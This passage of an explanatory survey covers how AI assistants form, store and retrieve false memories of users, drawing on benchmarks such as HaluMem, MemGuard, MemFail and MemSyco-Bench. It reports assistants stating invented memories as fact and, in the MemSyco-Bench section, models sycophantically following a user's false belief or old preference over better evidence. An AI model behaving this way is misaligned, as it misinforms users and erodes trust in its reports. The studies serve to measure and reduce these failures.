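| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |

The most accurate agent made the fewest searches, and the least accurate made the most. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared agents on the same question, so differences in question difficulty don't explain it. When agents disagreed, those with the correct answer had made 14 fewer searches on average but found 54 percentage points more of the marked documents.

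Liu and colleagues point out that an agent may search for a long time because it is failing, so this doesn't mean that searching harms accuracy. Finding the evidence mattered far more than the number of searches. On 366 questions, some agents found at least one marked document and others found none. Agents that found at least one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that found none.

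A test of callbacks should therefore record whether the model made a relevant search and whether it found the antecedent, instead of giving credit for every search. The agents' long, unsuccessful searches also suggest that searching needs a limit, because an agent that searches until it succeeds would never stop when a callback has no antecedent. Liu and colleagues estimate that stopping after 20 searches would have preserved 86–92% of each agent's accuracy, because useful evidence mostly appeared early. An assistant could probably stop much sooner when it searches one user's saved conversations for a hotel.

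### Answering from memory despite a search tool

A model may also fail to use a search tool when it most needs one. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg asked five of Anthropic's Claude models about an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which Jerry takes a lie-detector test. Models often attribute the test to his friend George, who is known for lying. Each model had access to a web search tool, but shubhamg recorded only whether it began by searching or by answering, and never ran the search itself.

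Each model received the question 48 times, half at low reasoning effort and half at high. Half of the runs included the system prompt from Anthropic's claude.ai app, and the other half did not.

| Model | Searched first | Answered from memory | Wrong answers from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 5 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 15 | 33 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 13 | 35 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3 | 45 | 18 |

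Opus 4.8 searched least and was the only model to give wrong answers from memory. Its Q was about 6% and its h0 was 40%. Its h1 is unknown because the search never ran, but three searches could not have changed H much. H would have been 37.5% if all three had led to correct answers and 44% if none had. Fable 5 also answered mostly from memory but made no errors, so a low query rate does not always indicate a problem when the model may know the answer. A low rate is more worrying for a callback, since the weights normally hold nothing about the user's past.

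The search test is small and covers a single question about one television series. Before data collection, shubhamg published six predictions for the wider study, but none concerned searching. Claude models did most of the grading, with spot checks by shubhamg. The results are best read as an example of a failure that can happen, and the rates would probably differ for other questions.

How often Opus 5 searched depended heavily on the system prompt and the effort level. Without the app's system prompt, it searched in 1 of 12 attempts at low effort and in all 12 at high effort. With the prompt, it searched in none at low effort and in 2 of 12 at high effort. In a separate test without tools, the same prompt reduced the share of replies in which Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected the user from 63% to 47%. A prompt can thus lower both Q and h0. These changes move H in opposite directions, and shubhamg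 notes that nobody has measured which effect is larger.

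## False memories that survive a lookup

Looking up a memory before stating it helps only if the search returns something true and the model reads it correctly. Many memory stores hold entries that a model has written from the record, rather than the record itself, and the model can make mistakes when it writes or updates them. The search may then return the wrong entry, or the answering model may misuse the right one. The table shows what can happen when a user asks in June for "the same hotel as last time".

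| Stage | What goes wrong | Hotel booked |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The user mentioned dinner "five minutes from our hotel". A model saved this as "Stayed at the Grand Plaza". | Grand Plaza |
| Updating | The user stayed at the Harbour Hotel in March and the Bellevue in May, but the store still gives the Harbour as the latest stay. | Harbour |
| Retrieving | The store lists both stays, but the search returns only the one in March. | Harbour |
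| Reading | The search returns both stays, and the model picks the older one. | Harbour |

In the first row the user never named a hotel, so the assistant's claim is a hallucinated memory. In the other rows the record contains the answer, and the error is distorted recall. The user can't easily tell these cases apart, because each booking follows a search that found a hotel.

### Errors in writing and updating

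Most tests of memory systems grade only the final answer. *HaluMem* also checks the stored memories after each conversation, which shows where an error began. Its conversations between users and an assistant are based on life histories of 20 fictional users, with changes of job, health and taste. The medium version has about 160,000 tokens per user. The long version adds unrelated factual questions and maths problems, for a total of about a million tokens per user. Both versions use the same 14,948 annotated memories and 3,467 questions.

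The conversations also contain 2,648 planted falsehoods. Each is close to the truth, and the assistant mentions it casually without the user reacting. A good system should leave these falsehoods out of the store.

The table gives results for the medium version. GPT-4o answered each question using the 20 most relevant stored memories, and also judged the answers.

| System | Facts stored | Accuracy of entries | Planted falsehoods ignored | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers with false content |
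|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 15.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 19.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 22.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 30.0% |
| Zep | not tested | not tested | not tested | 47.3% | 52.3% | 21.9% |

MemOS stored the most facts, but it also stored more than half of the planted falsehoods. In the long version it ignored only 28.9% of them. Memobase ignored most of the falsehoods in the medium version, but it also stored little of the other information, so this result doesn't show that it can recognise false claims.

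Every system wrote a wrong update in less than 2% of the cases where one was due, partly because most systems attempted few updates. Memobase made 5.20% of the due updates correctly and 0.55% wrongly, so about one in ten of its attempts was wrong (0.55/5.75). The same calculation gives 6.6% for Supermemory and 0.7% for MemOS. Missed updates are the bigger problem, because they can leave an old fact in the store with no sign that it is out of date. In many cases, though, the system had never stored the old fact either.

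The last column covers all questions, so it is not a hallucination rate. The systems did comparatively well on questions about things the user never mentioned, so many of the false answers probably come from distorted recall.

### Invented entries and stored inferences

*MemGuard* labels an entry as invented if no statement in the conversation, however remote, could have led to it, and as exaggerated if one could have. For example, "Stayed at the Grand Plaza" is exaggerated if it was inferred from the remark about dinner near the hotel and stored as fact. This kind of entry is harder to catch than an invented one because a reviewer who looks for its source will find a real message about the right trip.

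In either case, query-then-verify can fail. The assistant searches for the user's last hotel and finds "Stayed at the Grand Plaza, Lisbon, March". The entry passes the check because it matches the person and trip and includes the missing name. Searching again, or asking a second model whether the entry supports the claim, would not catch the mistake, because it is in the stored entry itself. Catching it would require checking the original message, in which the user never named the hotel.

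The false entry may come from the assistant itself. Suppose it wrote in March, "I hope the Grand Plaza was as good as last time," and the user had more important things to discuss and ignored the remark. If the system saves the remark as a fact about the user, a later lookup will seem to confirm what the assistant invented. This is snowballing across conversations, and *HaluMem* tests for it directly by planting falsehoods. Listeners normally let unimportant presuppositions pass, so software shouldn't treat a user's silence as confirmation.

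*MemGuard* examines 300 errors that existing memory systems made in tests of long conversations, to find out how often bad entries cause wrong answers. When the conversation could answer the question, 63.8% of the errors arose in retrieval. The other errors were answers to questions that the conversation left open, which makes them closer to unsupported callbacks. Of these, 97.7% arose when the memory system wrote the entry.

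That second figure is probably too high. GPT-5.2 labelled the errors, and it was instructed to attribute an error to writing whenever any stored entry, even a loosely related one, could plausibly have inspired the answer. It considered retrieval or the answering model only if it found no such entry. Suppose the store correctly records that the user had a health check, and the answering model then invents their blood type. The true entry could plausibly have inspired the invention, so GPT-5.2 might attribute the answering model's mistake to writing. Human reviewers agreed with 93% of the detailed labels, but that doesn't remove a bias built into the order of the questions.

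*MemGuard* addresses this by dividing memory into three stores: stable facts, events, and rules about how the assistant should behave. A model splits each conversation into small entries and assigns each to one store. It compares a new entry only with the 20 most relevant entries in the same store, then adds it, uses it to update an old entry, or discards it. Keeping the stores separate prevents a single event, such as a friend's recovery after taking ibuprofen, from overwriting a general fact, such as the problems ibuprofen can cause for people with asthma. Links connect entries in different stores.

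For each question, a model divides the search between the stores. If it gives events a weight of 0.7, facts 0.2 and rules 0.1, a search for 20 entries returns 14 events, 4 facts and 2 rules. The system then follows the links to find related entries.

*MemGuard*'s entries were 89.5% accurate on *HaluMem*, compared with 61.9% for the best earlier system, but the two systems used different models and different judges. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o on a random fifth of the data, *MemGuard* scored 74.5%, which removed more than half of the apparent gain. Its more accurate entries have not yet led to fewer false answers than the best competitor gives. *MemGuard*'s answers contained false content 16.3% of the time, compared with 15.2% for MemOS, although *MemGuard* used a weaker model to write them. It also took 17.8 seconds to write ten entries, compared with about 0.2 seconds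 for MemOS.

One step in *MemGuard* is called "self-verified extraction", but it checks only whether the model has left something out, not whether the conversation supports each entry. An entry that names the Grand Plaza would pass, and the step might even add it.

### Agents that trust their own notes

To learn from failure, some agents write an explanation of each failed attempt at a task and read it before trying again. If the explanation is false, the agent may act on it repeatedly.

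Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for this in old logs of agents that used GPT-3.5 Turbo for simulated household tasks. They measured how far an agent's notes repeated themselves. For n notes, the repetition rate is

(number of notes at least 85% similar to an earlier one)/(n − 1).

An agent with 11 notes, 6 of them near copies of earlier ones, has a rate of 6/10, or 60%. Dixit and colleagues called the notes frozen if the rate was at least 50%. The notes were frozen in 16 of the 50 tasks that needed any.

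They then checked whether the notes named the task's object. None of the 121 notes from the 16 tasks did. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the agent received the correct instructions before every attempt.

The published figures are inconsistent. According to one table, the agents eventually solved all 16 tasks, 12 of them within ten attempts, but a summary row in the same table lists none as solved. It is also hard to see how an agent thinking about a tomato could have finished a task that required a mug. The task names, which the researchers took from file directories, may not have matched the logs, in which case some of the notes may have been correct. Until somebody checks this, the result of 0 out of 121 is weak evidence that a false memory can override plain evidence.

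The researchers also reran the 16 tasks under several conditions, with up to ten attempts each. These runs can be compared with one another even if the old logs were mislabelled.

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Erase all notes before each attempt | 2 of 16 |
| Require each note to quote the failed step, explain it and give a new plan | 2 of 16 |
| Have a program list the failed and repeated actions for the agent | 3 of 16 |
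| Use GPT-4o mini with ordinary notes | 2 of 16 |

A plain reset did as well as asking the agent to examine its own mistakes more carefully. Supplying evidence from the log solved one more task, which could be luck. The evidence had a clearer effect on the notes. 86% of them named the right object, and the repetition rate fell to 10%, from 64% in the old logs. Part of that improvement is unsurprising, because the new prompt also repeated the task at the top. With GPT-4o mini, every note named the right object without any such help, but the agent still solved only two tasks.

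Two tasks that had taken 7 and 8 attempts in the old logs took only one each after the reset. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the notes had been hurting the agent's performance. That is plausible, but a labelling error in the old logs would affect this comparison too.

The kind of feedback may also matter. Notes froze in 82% of the online shopping tasks that Dixit and colleagues examined, where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, but in 17% of the programming tasks, where a failed test shows which case went wrong. These tasks differ in many other ways, but the pattern makes sense because an agent that knows only that it failed has to guess why, much as an assistant without the record has to guess the hotel.

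### A real record of the wrong trip

A search can also mislead the assistant when every entry in the store is true. Suppose the user wrote in March, "Back from Lisbon. The Harbour Hotel was lovely," and in May, "Back from Porto. Exhausting conference, but my talk went well." In June they ask for the same hotel as last time. A search for "hotel" finds the March message, which is about the right person and names a hotel where they really stayed. It is the wrong hotel, because "last time" means Porto, and the user never named the hotel there.

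This near miss is more convincing than an invented entry because the assistant can quote the user's own words. To catch it, the assistant has to search for later trips as well as hotels, and recognise that a message about a conference implies a hotel stay. It could then reply, "I have the Harbour Hotel from March, but you've been to Porto since. Where did you stay there?"

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems with questions designed to cause such failures by straining how the systems summarise, store and retrieve information. A judging model examined what each system had stored and retrieved to find where each error began. In 100 answers that people also graded, it classified the errors correctly 98.4% of the time.

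In one test, the system stores a profile of Yuki Tanaka, who avoids shellfish because it gives her hives, and the user then asks whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish. The system should answer that it has no information about him. All four memory systems did well on questions like this. But when they retrieved 20 memories instead of 5, giving the answering model more similar facts about other people to choose from, the model sometimes wrote that it didn't remember the person and then answered from someone else's habits anyway.

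The systems did worse on facts with conditions attached. Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown, but the system retrieved a memory that she does so "during certain visits to places", so the model answered "maybe" when asked about a trip to a resort. Another man builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10, but his stored profile left out the number. Similarly, if a user says "I stay at the Harbour Hotel only when my sister comes along", a system could store just a preference for the Harbour Hotel. An assistant would then use that preference for a business trip, because a shortened fact, like a repeated summary in a long story, is easy to mistake for a complete one.

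Garg and colleagues found that giving the memory systems a stronger internal model did not improve accuracy on most tasks and sometimes reduced it, partly because some models wrote longer entries that cluttered the context.

### Memories that outweigh better evidence

A model may rely on the wrong part of its context even when the right material is there. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model follows a user's earlier belief or preference despite better available evidence. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

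A first experiment added a false memory to factual questions. For example, a user might recall learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. These memories reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised the share of answers that agreed with the false suggestion from 24.3% to 52.3%.

The main benchmark hides the memories in earlier conversations. One of its five tasks gives the model a remembered preference and verified evidence that point to different answers. A user might have a favourite laptop when another laptop has better specifications for the job. The table shows how DeepSeek-V4-Flash performed with different ways of supplying the conversation history.

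| Source of the history | Correct | Followed the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search | 84.3% | 15.7% |
| A-Mem | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| Whole conversation | 59.7% | 40.3% |
| Mem0 | 41.7% | 51.0% |
| Supermemory | 0.7% | 98.0% |

Access to the whole conversation did not prevent errors, and a simple search worked better. The answering model also made a large difference. With A-Mem, the much smaller Qwen3-8B answered only 25.9% of cases correctly, even though it had both the evidence and the misleading memory in every case. With Mem0, A-Mem and another system, LightMem, the search had found the relevant memory in 61–62% of Qwen's errors across the benchmark.

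Another task resembles the hotel request in that the user's preference changes and the model has to use the latest one. Qwen answered correctly 53.1% of the time when Mem0 retrieved only the new preference, and 26.4% of the time when it also retrieved the old one. The questions differed between the two groups, so the old preference may not have caused the whole difference. Still, an assistant that finds both the Harbour Hotel and the Bellevue has to compare the dates.

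In some of these failures, the user did say what the system remembers, but the model gives it the wrong role. These are not hallucinated memories, though they can still lead to a false claim about the past. If a user once wrote "I always stay at the Grand Plaza", but the booking confirmation for their last stay is from the Harbour Hotel, the confirmation is better evidence of where they slept.

Adding the question "Are you sure?" lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score by 9.9 to 27.7 points, depending on how the model received the history. The question adds no evidence, and the misleading memory is still there when the model answers again. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the question reinforces answers the memory has already shaped. A model might also treat the question as a sign that its answer is wrong and abandon a correct one, but the average score wouldn't show whether this happened.

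### When stricter checks reject true memories

An assistant could demand stronger evidence before accepting any memory, but people often mention facts indirectly. "The Harbour was lovely" is good evidence of a hotel stay to someone who has read the whole conversation, but a strict checker might reject it because the message contains neither "hotel" nor "stayed".

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 callbacks, of which 800 are supported and 200 are not, and a search returns a plausible result for each. The numbers in this table are invented.

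| Check | True memories accepted | False memories accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% of 800 = 760 | 30% of 200 = 60 |
| Strict | 75% of 800 = 600 | 5% of 200 = 10 |

The strict check prevents 50 false memories but rejects 160 more true ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. The strict check is probably worth using before the assistant makes a nonrefundable payment, but probably not before it recommends a restaurant. If the assistant rejects a true memory, it wastes only a little of the user's time by asking which hotel they mean, but it misinforms them if it denies the memory.

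Xiang and colleagues measured a similar trade-off by instructing DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only when appropriate. When the model could see the whole conversation, its accuracy rose by 31.6 points on questions where a memory conflicted with better evidence. Accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points on questions that required a valid memory, such as requests for personal recommendations. The model seems to have used memories less in general, even when they were appropriate.

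A memory system that is strict about what it stores can also mislead an assistant later. On the long version of *HaluMem*, Mem0 ignored 87.7% of the planted falsehoods but stored only 3.2% of the facts it should have. An assistant that relied on such a store could search it perfectly, find nothing and wrongly conclude that the user had never mentioned a hotel.

### Keeping the evidence with the memory

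A more selective remedy is to keep enough information for the assistant to tell a well-supported memory from a doubtful one. The simplest way is to save the original conversations. Garg and colleagues tested a system that stored each conversation word for word and searched by similarity of meaning. Because it made no summaries, it could not lose a condition by summarizing, and it did best on questions about conditions. It did worst on questions that depended on several scattered facts, because nothing in the store connected them. It often beat at least one of the four memory systems but hardly ever beat them all, and it put far more text into the context than most of them.

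The assistant can, however, save both the original text and short entries. It can search the entries, then read the messages behind an entry before using it. To make this possible, each entry needs a provenance record, which shows where it came from. The entries in *MemGuard* have a title, details, a type and a date, but the published format includes no link to the source message. The next table shows what a fuller record might contain for two entries about the trip to Lisbon.

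| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The user's hotel was five minutes from the Blue Anchor. | The user stayed at the Grand Plaza. |
| Speaker | User | None |
| Source | Message of 14 March | Message of 14 March |
| Original words | "only five minutes from our hotel" | "only five minutes from our hotel" |
| Status | Stated | Inferred |

An assistant that found the second entry could offer the Grand Plaza as a guess but not report it as a memory. The speaker field would let software refuse to treat the assistant's own remarks as facts about the user until the user confirmed them. The status field is the least reliable, because the model that draws an inference also has to label it correctly. Checking the original words gives a second chance to catch a mislabelled inference.

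None of these studies measured how much such records reduce hallucinated memories, or tested the effect of marking inferences. *MemGuard* keeps facts, events and rules in three separate stores, but each store can mix what users said with what a model inferred, so its results don't show whether marking inferences helps. A fair test would give the same model the same entries with and without the extra fields, then compare its replies to supported and unsupported callbacks.

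The model may also misread provenance records. Qwen often chose an outdated preference even when the new one was in its context. For questions about the latest stay, software could compare the dates and pass only the most recent entry to the model, while keeping older entries in the store for users who ask where they stayed in March.
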